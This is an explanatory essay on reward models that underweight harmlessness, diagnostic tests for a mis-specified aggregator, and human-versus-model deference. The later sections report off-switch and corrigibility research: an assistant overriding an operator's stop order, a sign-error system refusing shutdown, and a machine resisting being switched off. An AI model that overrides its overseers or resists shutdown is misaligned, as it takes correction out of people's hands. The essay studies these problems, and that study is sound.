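Suppose two travellers have satisfaction scores of 9 and 3. Equal weights give the plan 6 points, and weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give it 6.3. If both scored 6, changing the weights would make no difference. Instability in the weights therefore matters most when a plan serves some people much better than others. For groups of eight, this instability moved the score by an average of 14% of the standard deviation among versions of the same plan, and by about 38% at the 95th percentile. It accounted for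 only 2–7% of the total variance in scores. Zheng and colleagues propose fixing the weights before the judge sees any answer.

Style can affect even a judge whose only task is to assess safety. According to *Style Over Substance* (2026), adding one decorative sentence to an answer, without altering its substance, changed 8–20% of the safety verdicts of certain judges, including a guard model already in use. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a smaller effect in reward models, some of which favoured the familiar style of particular language models. That preference was associated with about 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average, and 4–16% for individual models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that judges may also favour answers from related models, which creates a conflict of interest when a model grades a safety-filtered version of itself.

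If style affects a harmlessness score, an aggregator that also has a style score may give harmlessness less weight, because the style score already captures part of what the harmlessness score measures. Raising the harmlessness weight by hand would then reward style as well as safety.

### Optimising answers against the score

A reward model affects the answers a chatbot learns to give, unlike a weather model, which has no effect on the weather. Developers train the chatbot to produce the answers that score highest, so any quality that doesn't count toward the score can get worse.

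Selection alone can make a chatbot's answers more harmful when the reward ignores harmlessness. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers to a risky question, and a developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The reward measures only helpfulness, which has a correlation of −0.3 with harmlessness among these answers. If both follow a normal distribution, the chosen answer is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on helpfulness, so its expected harmlessness is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations below the mean. If the developer had used the formula only to forecast, leaving out harmlessness would not have affected the answers.

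*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when optimisation continues without limit. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with every one of them. A constraint function C, which also rises with every attribute, limits which combinations are possible, so beyond some point the system can improve one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The system pursues a fixed reward that rises with some attributes but leaves out at least one.

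Their first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could get a higher reward by reducing an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to improve a rewarded one.

That need not be a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Suppose that, for every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then fully optimising any increasing reward that omits an attribute will bring utility down to any given level or below, if the attribute's lowest possible value is low enough. The condition on the set is also necessary for this guarantee.

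For example, suppose a chatbot's helpfulness h and harmlessness s must satisfy h + s ≤ 10, and the value of its answers to people is

U = −2^(−h) − 2^(−s)

Each extra point of either quality is worth less than the one before. The reward is simply h.

| Helpfulness (h) | Harmlessness (s) | Reward | Value to people (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −1.00 |
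| 15 | −5 | 15 | −32.00 |

The first stage of training helps people because the chatbot was too cautious at the start. A developer who checked the results at that stage would conclude that the reward worked. Further training raises the reward but makes people worse off. This loss would stop at a value of about −1 if harmlessness could not fall below 0, and would otherwise continue indefinitely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example, a system that recommends online content. Its designers reward advertising revenue and engagement quality, which they can measure, and leave out content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting level.

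The theorem covers attributes that the reward omits completely, but a very small weight can have the same result. In the chatbot example, replacing the reward with h + 0.04s would not change the outcome, because giving up a point of harmlessness lowers the reward by only 0.04, while the point of helpfulness gained in exchange raises it by 1. A weight that makes little difference to a forecast can be far too small to preserve a quality when a system optimises the reward.

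Actual training is less extreme than the case the theorem describes. The standard procedure penalises the chatbot when its answers become very different from the original model's, which usually stops the optimisation well short of its limit. Helpfulness and harmlessness also don't conflict on most requests. The theorem doesn't predict how soon the damage starts, or whether a particular chatbot will reach that point.

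Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify ways to avoid the loss. If the system can hold every omitted attribute constant, any increase in a suitably chosen reward is a real improvement, but designers would have to know which attributes to protect. People can also revise the reward as the situation changes, each time including the attributes that matter most then. This can guarantee improvement if the system changes the world slowly relative to the revisions and does not waste resources. In the table, such a revision would add harmlessness to the reward by the time h reached 5.

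Adding a neglected criterion can itself cause harm if the criterion is only a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that gets a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal and a large one for reaching the final goal. Reaching the final goal takes the system away from the rewards for a long time, so it earns more by staying at the intermediate goal. A chatbot rewarded for asking clarifying questions might keep asking them instead of answering.

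Revising the reward also requires information about the qualities it currently leaves out. A company that stopped measuring harmlessness because the fitted weight was zero would need one fewer judge, but it would lose the scores that could show when the chatbot's answers became more harmful.

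## Tests that separate irrelevance from mis-specification

Before a company drops a criterion with a near-zero weight, or raises the weight by hand, it can run tests to find out why the weight is so low. The seven tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first four mostly use data the developer already has, the fifth needs a different target, and the last two need new cases and new judgements.

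### Step 1: Check that the criterion varies and is rated reliably

The developer counts how often each value of the criterion occurs and measures the criterion twice in a sample of cases. If nearly all the values are the same, or the two measurements often conflict, the model could have given even an important criterion a low weight. Either result makes a hidden effect more plausible, but the criterion could still be irrelevant.

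Automated judges often do badly on both checks. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that language models' ratings bunched near the top of the scale, produced frequent ties and changed from run to run. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model on one benchmark gave the same verdict across all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. On another benchmark, some models rated coherence consistently but fluency inconsistently, so a developer has to check each criterion separately.

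Individual people can be unreliable too. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from real differences between cases rather than random error. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), one person's ratings had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55. The average of three such ratings would have a reliability of 0.74 to 0.78, according to a standard formula.

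For a linear model with a single criterion, *Reflection on modern methods* gives the relationship

fitted weight = reliability × true weight

With several criteria, the result also depends on R², the share of the score's variance that the other criteria predict. If those criteria have no measurement error,

fitted weight = true weight × (reliability − R²) / (1 − R²)

With a reliability of 0.6 and an R² of 0.3, the estimated weight shrinks to 43% of its true size. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* notes that corrections for this shrinkage are only approximate for logistic regression.

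If the corrected weight is still close to zero, random error probably doesn't explain it. Systematic error still could, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

### Step 2: Compare the association alone and given the others

The developer measures how the criterion relates to the target, first alone and then with the other criteria in the model. If a clear association disappears in the second analysis, this suggests that the criterion is redundant, as with homework marks and the mock exam. It does not show that the overlap will last, or that the criterion has no causal effect through the others.

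If neither analysis shows an association, the criterion may be irrelevant. But the same result could come from a treatment that cancels the criterion's effect, a relationship that rises and then falls, or a target that leaves out what the criterion affects. Sometimes an association appears only when the model includes the other criteria, so a developer who screened criteria one at a time would wrongly discard that criterion.

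### Step 3: Search near-equivalent models

The developer then looks for the range of weights that the criterion can take in models that predict almost as well as the best one. For a linear model with standardised scores, if the developer accepts a loss of e in explained variance, the range is

best weight ± √(e / (1 − R²))

where R² has the same meaning as in step 1. For a loss of one percentage point, the range is ±0.12 when R² is 0.3 and ±0.32 when R² is 0.9.

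A wide range of weights is evidence that the criterion is redundant, while a narrow range around zero makes it unlikely that the low weight is an accident of fitting. But all the models in the search share the same target, cases and measurements, so the search cannot detect a fault in any of those. A narrow range can also include a severe penalty for a rare violation, because rarity makes the standardised weight small.

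### Step 4: Fit a flexible or monotone model

If a model that allows curved relationships and interactions predicts new cases better than the original, and the improvement involves the disputed criterion, the original formula was probably wrong.

Kitch and Shah describe a quicker check, the Ramsey RESET test. The developer adds powers of the linear model's own predictions, such as their squares, as extra inputs. If the true relationship is linear, these should not improve the fit. If they do, the test shows that the formula is wrong but does not identify a better one.

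The RESET test can easily miss a problem with a criterion that has no weight, because the predictions carry almost no information about it. In the soup example, the linear model predicted the same rating for every bowl, and squaring identical predictions adds no information. Plotting the model's errors against the amount of salt would reveal the rise and fall in ratings.

A good result at this step does not rule out a veto, because the data, like the jar factory's records, may contain no case in which one applied.

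### Step 5: Change the target or time horizon

The developer keeps the same cases and criteria but trains the model to predict a different target the overseers could have meant, such as survival over 15 years instead of five, or trained reviewers' verdicts instead of users' votes. If the criterion gains substantial weight, the disagreement is at least partly about the target, though the test does not show which target is right. If the weight stays near zero for every plausible target, the criterion is more likely to be irrelevant, but a shortage of informative cases could still explain the result.

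Trying a new target may not require a full set of new labels. Sprejer and colleagues cite Ashok and May (2025), who found that results can be as precise when people supply about a tenth of the data as when they supply all of it.

### Step 6: Collect cases in which only this criterion differs

The developer makes or finds pairs of cases that match on everything except the disputed criterion, and collects new labels for them. This is usually the most informative step because it rules out several explanations at once. The criterion varies within each pair, so its effect cannot be missed for lack of variation. The other criteria stay fixed, so its effect cannot be attributed to them. The pairs can also include combinations missing from the original data, such as an answer that is polite, accurate and dangerous.

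The same pairs can test the judge, the labels and the model separately:

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The judge's marks do not differ | The measurement is faulty |
| The marks differ, but the labels do not | The criterion does not affect this target |
| The marks and labels differ, but the model's scores do not | The training data or the formula hid the effect |

These results apply only to the kinds of cases in the pairs, and the second result does not rule out a wrong target. This step is also harder when the target is a real outcome. For example, researchers can't give a patient asthma to test its effect. Doctors can compare two invented patients who differ only in asthma, but their answers would show what they believe, not how asthma affects death rates. The closest equivalent for outcomes is an experiment, such as approving a random sample of loan applicants.

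### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a violation lowers an answer's rating by 1 point, and ratings have a standard deviation of 2. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect (the power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect (the significance level). With equal numbers of answers with and without the violation, the number in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 1² ≈ 63

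The 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for 5% significance and 80% power. Estimating the standard deviation from the data adds about one answer per arm, so the developer needs about 64 per arm, or 128 in all.

If the developer instead draws answers at random, and a share p of them contain the violation, the total is approximately

N = 32 / (p(1 − p))

For p = 0.5, this again gives 128 answers. For violations that occur in 1 answer in 1,000, it gives about 32,000, or 250 times as many. Only about 32 of those answers would contain a violation, and the clean ones do little to improve the estimate.

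Rating two versions of the same answer can further reduce the number of cases needed, because it cancels out differences between questions that affect the ratings of both versions. If the ratings of the two versions correlate at 0.75, about 18 pairs are enough. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many cases in any of these designs.

Failing to detect an effect does not prove that it is zero. With 64 answers per arm, the 95% interval extends about 0.7 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would therefore rule out a 1-point effect but not a half-point one. The developer should decide beforehand what size of effect would be too small to matter.

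### Contrast cases for chatbot answers

A language model can produce the second version of an answer by rewriting the first, but it tends to change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tested this problem by adding typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then estimated how much beginning with a vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should have been about zero.

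One of these reviews scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typing errors, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite made the review begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a false effect of 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero even as the researchers added more errors, unlike estimates from single rewrites or simple averages.

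The correction works if the rewriter makes the same side changes in both directions and those changes affect the score independently of the criterion. These conditions may not hold for harmlessness, because making a dangerous answer safe often removes useful detail, and making a safe answer dangerous may add some. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which trains reward models on similar rewrites, describes those rewrites as approximations. Someone should therefore read a sample of the pairs.

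Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed people and models pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Language models used as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The researchers then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost, and the average conflict fell to 32.5%.

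Contrast cases can also reveal criteria that influence a model even though nobody chose them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then used altered answers to filter those explanations, leaving six candidate biases. Training on pairs that targeted such biases improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general performance.

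### Step 7: Ask overseers to choose where they and the model disagree

The developer scores each case twice, once with the fitted weights and once with the weights the overseers stated, then looks for pairs that the two scores rank in opposite orders. Suppose the fitted score counts only helpfulness, while the overseers' score is 0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × harmlessness. One answer gets 9 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, and another gets 7 and 8. The fitted score is higher for the first answer, but the overseers' score is higher for the second, by 7.4 to 7.0.

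Overseers then choose between the answers without seeing either score. If their choices mostly match the importance they stated, the model probably fails to represent what they want. If they mostly agree with the model, they probably overstated the criterion's importance. The developer can also use pairs with larger and larger gains in helpfulness to test whether overseers would ever give up some harmlessness in exchange or treat it as a veto.

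The overseers' choices do not prove that they are right about the facts. For example, a doctor's choice between two patients reveals the doctor's priority or prediction, but not which patient would live longer.

### Robots that notice a missing criterion

Roboticists have built systems that detect when a person cares about something that the model leaves out. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that people could correct by pushing. Someone who pushes the arm away from their body may also lower it slightly. If the robot's model includes height above the table but not distance from the person, a standard learning method would then wrongly give more weight to staying close to the table.

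Their method compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

confidence = k / (2 × (actual effort − smallest effort))

Effort is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of dimensions the push acts in, such as seven for an arm with seven joints. Suppose the smallest effort is 2. An actual effort of 2.5 gives a confidence of 7, so the known features explain the push well. An actual effort of 9 gives a confidence of 0.5, which suggests the person was trying to correct something else. When confidence is low, the robot barely changes its weights.

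In recorded pushes from 12 people, confidence was higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). The researchers also asked 12 participants to correct a robot that was learning as it moved. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method left its path closer to the desired one than the standard method did (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. The new method can detect that a feature is missing, but not which one.

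Even this detection can fail when the missing feature is correlated with one the model has. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the method to complete demonstrations. They asked 12 people to guide a cup of coffee while keeping it away from their own bodies, a feature the robot did not have. From one starting position, the robot's confidence was correctly low. From another, some of the paths also avoided a laptop, a feature the robot did have, and it confidently attributed those paths to the laptop. Its confidence fell again for paths that avoided the person but not the laptop. A reward model could make the same mistake with politeness and harmlessness if its data contain no polite, harmful answers.

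A feature may get a near-zero weight because it does not matter or because the demonstrator was attending to something else. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models demonstrations by giving each feature a weight and an attention level, and only their product affects behaviour. If the product is zero, no number of similar demonstrations will show which of the two is zero.

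One robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, compares the variation with simulations, and asks for new demonstrations that address the uncertain feature. In a study of 12 people, the learned behaviour's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, fell by 0.018 when participants received no guidance, and fell by 0.016 when they watched the robot's current behaviour.

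The benefit depended on treating the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the named feature. Without that adjustment, the change was −0.017. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three groups, the groups no longer differed significantly. The researchers had told everyone in advance that all the features mattered, so the study did not test whether the robot could recognise when a person truly didn't care about a feature. They suggest that a future robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

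Their next system, described in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), asks people to choose between two movements, much as in steps 6 and 7. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-covered features and discards what they implied about uncertain ones. In simulations, it performed 13.0% better than a standard method after five questions, and the largest gain in any setting was 30.8%. In a study of 12 people, the new method improved the result, and so did explaining which feature to look at.

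The study gave the robot a correct list of uncertain features, but in practice a mistaken list would misdirect the questions. In some simulations, telling people to consider only the uncertain feature helped at first but later made the results worse, because their answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. Developers of reward models therefore need pairs in which criteria conflict as well as pairs in which only one criterion differs.

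### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a company trains an aggregator on 10,000 rated answers from its chatbot to predict users' ratings, which run from 0 to 10. A language model marks each answer out of 10 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, politeness and harmlessness. The users' ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and the aggregator explains half of their variance. Harmlessness gets a standardised weight of 0.01, although the safety team calls it the most important criterion.

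| Step | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% of harmlessness marks are 9 or 10, and 10 answers are seriously harmful. Reliability is 0.6 and R² is 0.3, so the corrected weight is 0.02 | Too few harmful answers; noise matters little |
| 2 | Harmlessness correlates 0.10 with ratings by itself, but its weight is 0.01 once politeness and the other criteria are in the model | Redundancy |
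| 3 | Weights from −0.11 to 0.13 cost at most one percentage point of explained variance | The data do not require a weight of exactly zero |
| 4 | The curve is flat for marks above 4. Harmful answers score 0.3 points below the prediction (95% interval −1.2 to 0.6) | No visible threshold, but too few cases to exclude one |
| 5 | The weight rises to 0.06 when reviewers who apply the company's safety policy rate the same answers | A wrong target |

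Step 6 shows why collecting more user ratings would not work, even though the company might at this point blame the shortage of harmful answers and the overlap with politeness. The company prepares a safe and a dangerous answer to each of 64 questions, matched on the other four criteria. Volunteers from among its users each rate one answer and learn the purpose afterwards.

The judge gives the dangerous answer a lower harmlessness mark in 62 of the 64 pairs, so the measurement works for these cases. On average, the users rate the safe answers 6.9 and the dangerous ones 6.8, a difference of 0.1 (95% interval −0.6 to 0.8). The policy reviewers rate them 7.1 and 2.1, a difference of 5.0 (4.3 to 5.7).

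Collecting more user ratings would therefore only give a more precise estimate of a small effect. Politeness does not replace harmlessness, because the reviewers still see a large difference between equally polite answers. Harmlessness has little or no effect on users' ratings, and those ratings are the wrong target for a company that wants its chatbot to follow the safety policy.

For step 7, the safety team judges 40 pairs in which the more harmful answer is also more helpful. In the 20 pairs with serious harm, the team always chooses the safer answer, however large the difference in helpfulness. With only 20 pairs, the true rate could still be as low as 83%. In the 20 pairs with mild harm, the team chooses the more helpful answer nine times, usually when it leads by more than three marks. When the company repeats ten pairs a week later in reverse order, nine choices stay the same.

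The model is mis-specified, mainly because it was trained on the wrong target, but also because its formula has no veto for serious harm. The company should train the harmlessness part of the score on the reviewers' labels and include the contrast cases. It should also change the formula so that mild harm trades off against helpfulness and serious harm rules an answer out.

Raising the old weight by hand would be a weaker fix, because a sufficiently helpful answer could still offset a low harmlessness mark. If harmlessness marks have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the weight is 0.13, the highest in step 3, a fall in harmlessness from 10 to 2 would lower the score by about 2.6 points.

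### What the tests cannot settle

If the company only wanted to forecast users' ratings, the near-zero weight would be correct, even with the same test results. The tests can show that harmlessness has different weights under two targets, but choosing between the targets means deciding what the model is for.

Overseers' choices are also an imperfect standard. Suppose an overseer reverses 20% of their choices when they see the same pairs again. If the errors are random and equally likely in every pair, about 11% of the choices are mistakes, so even a perfect model of the overseer's preferences would match only about 89% of them. Such errors usually concentrate in close cases, which are often the ones in dispute.

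A group's majority preferences can be inconsistent even if each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose one overseer ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score can reproduce all three majorities, whatever weights it uses.

Developers can also get the answer they want by repeating the tests. If a criterion is irrelevant to 20 targets, a developer who tests each at the 5% level will get one false alarm on average. Writing down the targets, the sample size and the smallest effect that matters before testing makes it harder to select a convenient result.

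## Whether to trust the model or the overseers

Tests can leave the reason for a near-zero weight uncertain, and someone still has to decide whether to follow the model or the people who object to it. The usual argument for the model has three steps:

1. Statistical rules usually predict at least as well as experts.
2. This rule predicts well.
3. We should therefore accept the weight it gives to each criterion.

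### The record of statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the first claim famous in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' judgements with fixed formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them.

William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. They were clearly more accurate in 33–47% of the studies and clearly less accurate in 6–16%, depending on the method of analysis. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes the formulas' advantage as small but consistent.

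Models and clinicians still sometimes predict about equally well. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* covered patients treated for self-injury. The model's predictions were correct for about 67% of patients and the clinicians' for about 63%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adding the clinicians' predictions to the model did not improve it. There was also no evidence that the more confident predictions were more accurate.

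The first step is therefore sound as a claim about averages, and a developer can check the second by testing the model on new cases. The third step does not follow from them, because these studies scored whole predictions rather than individual weights. Dawes's equal weights predicted well without being learned from data. A formula's success is evidence for combining the criteria consistently, but much weaker evidence for any one weight, since a nearly equivalent model with a different weight would have passed the same test.

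The studies also judged experts and formulas on the same outcome. A model that forecasts medical bills better than doctors do may still be worse than they are at recognising illness.

*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes a proposal by some researchers that people choose the criteria and a model combine them. This gives each the task it does well, but it assumes that the target and the data are right, and the overseers often dispute that.

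### Broken legs

Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. If the formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, someone who knows the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. Broken legs are so rare that a model fitted to thousands of Fridays might give them no weight, even though this one determines whether the professor will go.

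Experts see too many "broken legs", cases they treat as exceptions to the formula. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert reverses 20 of them. If the expert picks those 20 at random, on average 16 right answers become wrong and 4 wrong ones become right, so accuracy falls to 68%. To break even, the expert's 20 reversals must include 10 of the formula's 20 mistakes.

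About 90% of the bail judges in one US city did worse than their court's risk algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

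The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues and used the recorded facts in much the same way, but they seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

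Studies cited in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, 2022) similarly found that clinicians' overrides made a risk assessment tool for young offenders less predictive. People may also fail to intervene when they should. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova, described in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

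Having the overseers work with the model does not reliably solve the problem. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that, on average in these experiments, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

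This evidence counts against overriding the model in individual cases. It is less relevant to an overseer's claim that a criterion deserves more weight in every case. The doctors who objected to the asthma rule were challenging it for all patients, and a researcher could check their explanation of how the records came to be misleading.

### The case for the overseers

Overseers can claim authority on three grounds. They know things the data lack, they set the model's purpose, and they answer for the result.

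People have useful private knowledge, but they don't always know when to rely on it. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. But the paper also cites a 2009 experiment in which people forecast their enjoyment of an event more accurately from another person's reaction than from information about the event, though they believed the information would make their forecasts more accurate.

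The second ground is stronger, because people have to choose the target a model is fitted to. Someone had to decide, for example, that a liver model should count five years of survival. The third ground supports the second, because patients can question a hospital director and a court can hold a bank liable. That accountability is a reason to let overseers decide what the model is for, but it doesn't make them better forecasters.

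One objection to trusting the overseers is that they describe their priorities inaccurately, as the stockbrokers did when they overstated the importance of minor criteria. This is a stronger reason to doubt the exact weights they state than to doubt their choice of purpose.

Self-interest and prejudice are more serious, because they can distort the purpose too. A lender may prefer a target that measures its own losses and ignores hardship among borrowers, and an AI company may prefer ratings from satisfied users to a count of injured third parties. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from algorithmic sentencing advice. The review suggests that bias may explain the longer sentences for Black defendants.

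Overseers and stakeholders also disagree, so "trust the overseers" may not give a single answer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that if some values have no common measure, there is no single true utility function for a machine to learn. If so, even honest overseers could not supply one correct set of weights.

### The off-switch game

Computer scientists have studied the same conflict from the machine's side, asking when a system designed to serve a person should accept that person's instruction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can take an action worth U to a person. Only the person knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

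Suppose an email assistant has drafted a reply that reveals another customer's address. A prompt reply is worth 2 points to the operator. If the operator minds the leak, the reply loses 10 points, for a total of −8. The assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator minds.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Send at once | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1.0 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Wait for the operator | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |

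Waiting is best because the operator will stop the email only if it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

People make mistakes, so the researchers also let the person permit the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

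This is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, with β measuring how error-prone the person is. The robot now gains from waiting only if its uncertainty about U outweighs the person's errors. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to wait for a fallible person. Not waiting is sometimes right, as with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because that would make it useless. In the simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

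The original game also gives the person all the relevant knowledge. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, divide it between the two. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system the computer runs. The assistant knows only which version the deletion code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

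| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without revealing the type of code, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the riskier version 2.0 code. Full deference or full autonomy would waste what one of them knows. A party that knows everything relevant that the other knows can safely decide alone.

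### Robots that lack a feature

A robot can also learn what a person values from a series of orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) assume that a person scores each action by a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot estimates the weights from the orders so far and takes the action that scores highest under those estimates.

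The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order, and its advantage is the extra value it produces compared with always obeying. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. If the robot's model is correct and it uses the average of its beliefs about the weights, its advantage is never negative. The advantage is zero only if the robot ends up obeying every order, which is the best policy only if the person makes no mistakes.

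That result depends on which features the robot's model includes. In simulations with ten true features, a robot whose model also had irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have at first, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is far better than including too few. For a learned aggregator, that is a reason to keep measuring a criterion even when its fitted weight is close to zero.

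The email assistant example shows why a missing feature is so harmful. Suppose the operator does mind leaks and orders the assistant to stop. Operators give the wrong instruction 10% of the time, whichever instruction is right, and the assistant uses this error rate to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

| Probability that leaks matter, before the order | After the order | Expected value of sending | Assistant's choice |
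|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | −3.0 | Stops |
| 1% | 8% | +1.2 | Sends |
| 0% (no such feature) | 0% | +2.0 | Sends |

In the second row, the probability after the order is (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.083. The assistant concludes that the operator is probably mistaken, sends the email and causes a loss of 8 points. It would have obeyed if its starting probability had been at least 2.7%.

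The assistant's arithmetic is correct, and if leaks really mattered to only 1 operator in 100, sending would be right on average. But if the 1% came from past emails that contained no leaks, the assistant would be treating a lack of evidence as evidence that operators don't care.

If the errors in a second order to stop were independent of those in the first, the second order would raise the 1% assistant's probability to 45% and change its decision. No number of orders would change the decision of the assistant without the feature, because it can explain each one only as another mistake.

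Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders without question. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone, then checks whether the ordered action is the best one under those weights. If the robot's list of features is complete, it nearly always should be. If it often isn't, the robot probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, this test removed much of the harm from missing features and lowered performance only slightly when none were missing.

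### When the model of values is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a programming mistake that more orders cannot correct. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the system's formula has a sign error, so it calculates 54 where the true value is −50. The faulty system always takes the risky action.

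The −50 occurs in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the person orders. An off switch does not help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the faulty system calculates that obeying would lose 54 points. If the programmers instead force the system to stop on command, the person can order the safe action and switch off any system that disobeys. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

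Even the forced stop fails if the system can avoid situations where the switch works. Carey also shows that the test for missing features can fail. A system that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one will seem to predict every order perfectly, and may then always choose the bad one. He recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. The same reasoning supports keeping a veto on seriously harmful answers outside the learned score.

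AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a further problem that he calls *fully updated deference*. An uncertain machine defers because it can learn about its goal from people's behaviour. But it might do better to observe people until it has learned all it can, then pursue the goal itself. At that point it has no reason to defer. It cannot reduce any remaining doubt, so it acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, as if it had one fixed goal. A machine that foresees this may resist being switched off now.

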